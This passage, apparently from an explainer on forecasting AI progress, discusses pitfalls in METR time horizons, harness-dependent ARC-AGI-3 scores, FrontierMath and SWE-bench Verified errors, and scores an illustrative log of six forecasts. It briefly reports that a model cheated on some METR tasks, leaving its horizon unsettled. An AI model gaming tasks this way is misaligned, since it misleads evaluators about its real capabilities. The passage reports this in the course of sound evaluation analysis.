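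The estimates can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025.

In June 2026, METR (2026) couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
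|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. If your log specified METR's standard method, the answer to record would be 11.3 hours, but it would be a mistake to revise your view of AI much because of that figure.

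Scores can also depend on the software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores from the same day for the model on the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. A forecast of 80% would have been much too high or much too low, depending on the harness.

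The questions in a benchmark can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June correction to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, after which 43 of the 50 hardest problems remained. The AI Digest respondents' nearly perfect forecast for 2025 was about the uncorrected set, so its accuracy probably owed more to luck than it seemed to.

SWE-bench Verified has the most serious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed. At least 59% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training,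 which would raise their scores.

This may explain why the best score in 2025 was lower than the AI Digest respondents had predicted. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. It also affects forecasts that were still open, such as Khoja's in *AI and Its Consequences*, which gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% by the end of August 2026. By then, a score that high might have meant only that a model had memorised some answers.

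METR's newest results will cause a similar problem for many forecasts that end in December 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. AI systems did worse when the work required judgement. For example, METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This weakness won't show up in a log if every question is about tasks a computer can mark, so at least one question should be about work that people have to judge.

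The total computing power in Epoch AI's data-centre database will grow as Epoch AI adds more sites, even if nobody builds anything. In September, Epoch AI expanded the database to 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A forecast about a named site or the largest single site avoids this problem.

### A log from December 2025

Suppose someone had written six forecasts on 1 December 2025. The values are invented but roughly follow what was known then. For example, the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours and 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The forecaster also decided that if Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, the new version would count, and that Stargate capacity would count only once Oracle confirmed it.

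| Indicator and date | 10% | 50% | 90% | Outcome | In range? | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon published by METR, 31 March 2026 | 3 hours | 4.5 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | No | 2.75 hours |
| Best FrontierMath Tier 4 score, 30 September 2026 | 15% | 35% | 65% | 97.6% | No | 23 points |
| Best ECI score, 15 November 2026 | 161 | 168 | 175 | 174 | Yes | 1.5 points |
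| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, mid-August 2026 | $45 billion | $70 billion | $120 billion | At least $105 billion | Yes | $8.3 billion |
| 2026 capital expenditure planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, after first-quarter results | $490 billion | $600 billion | $750 billion | $725 billion | Yes | $29.5 billion |
| Capacity running at Stargate's American sites, 30 September 2026 | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW | Yes | 0.04 GW |

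The revenue outcome is the least certain. It is the sum of two reported minimums, $65 billion for Anthropic (Reuters, citing a single source) and $40 billion for OpenAI (The Business Times). The loss is calculated from that sum, $105 billion, but the true total was higher, and the forecast missed if it was above $120 billion.

Four of the six ranges contained the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would expect about five, but would get four or fewer about a third of the time. The medians look worse, because five of the six outcomes were above them. If the medians were good and the questions were independent, five or more outcomes would be higher than their medians about 11% of the time. But the horizon, FrontierMath and ECI questions all depend on how good the best models were, so the evidence of a bias is weaker than the 11% figure suggests.

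The two misses have different causes. The horizon forecast was based on a figure that was out of date within three weeks. On 19 December, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. If the forecaster had waited until then and expected the same growth, the 90% value would have been about 14 hours and the range would have contained the outcome. Like the LEAP experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, the FrontierMath forecast underestimated how quickly scores can rise in the middle of a benchmark's range. If the forecaster had decided to drop any benchmark its owner corrected, this question wouldn't have counted, and the record would have been four out of five.

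The capital expenditure forecast was too low, but it was better than one based on the growth of about 20% a year that analysts had tended to expect. A forecaster who relied on that rate and wrote $450 billion, $490 billion and $550 billion would have had a loss of about $101 billion, more than three times the actual forecaster's loss. The actual forecaster had learned from the analysts' earlier misses and expected nearly 50% growth.

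Only the Stargate outcome was below its median, so raising every forecast for 2027 would be a mistake. It makes more sense for this forecaster to raise the medians for model performance and revenue somewhat, widen the ranges for benchmarks in the middle of their scale, and leave the construction forecasts alone.
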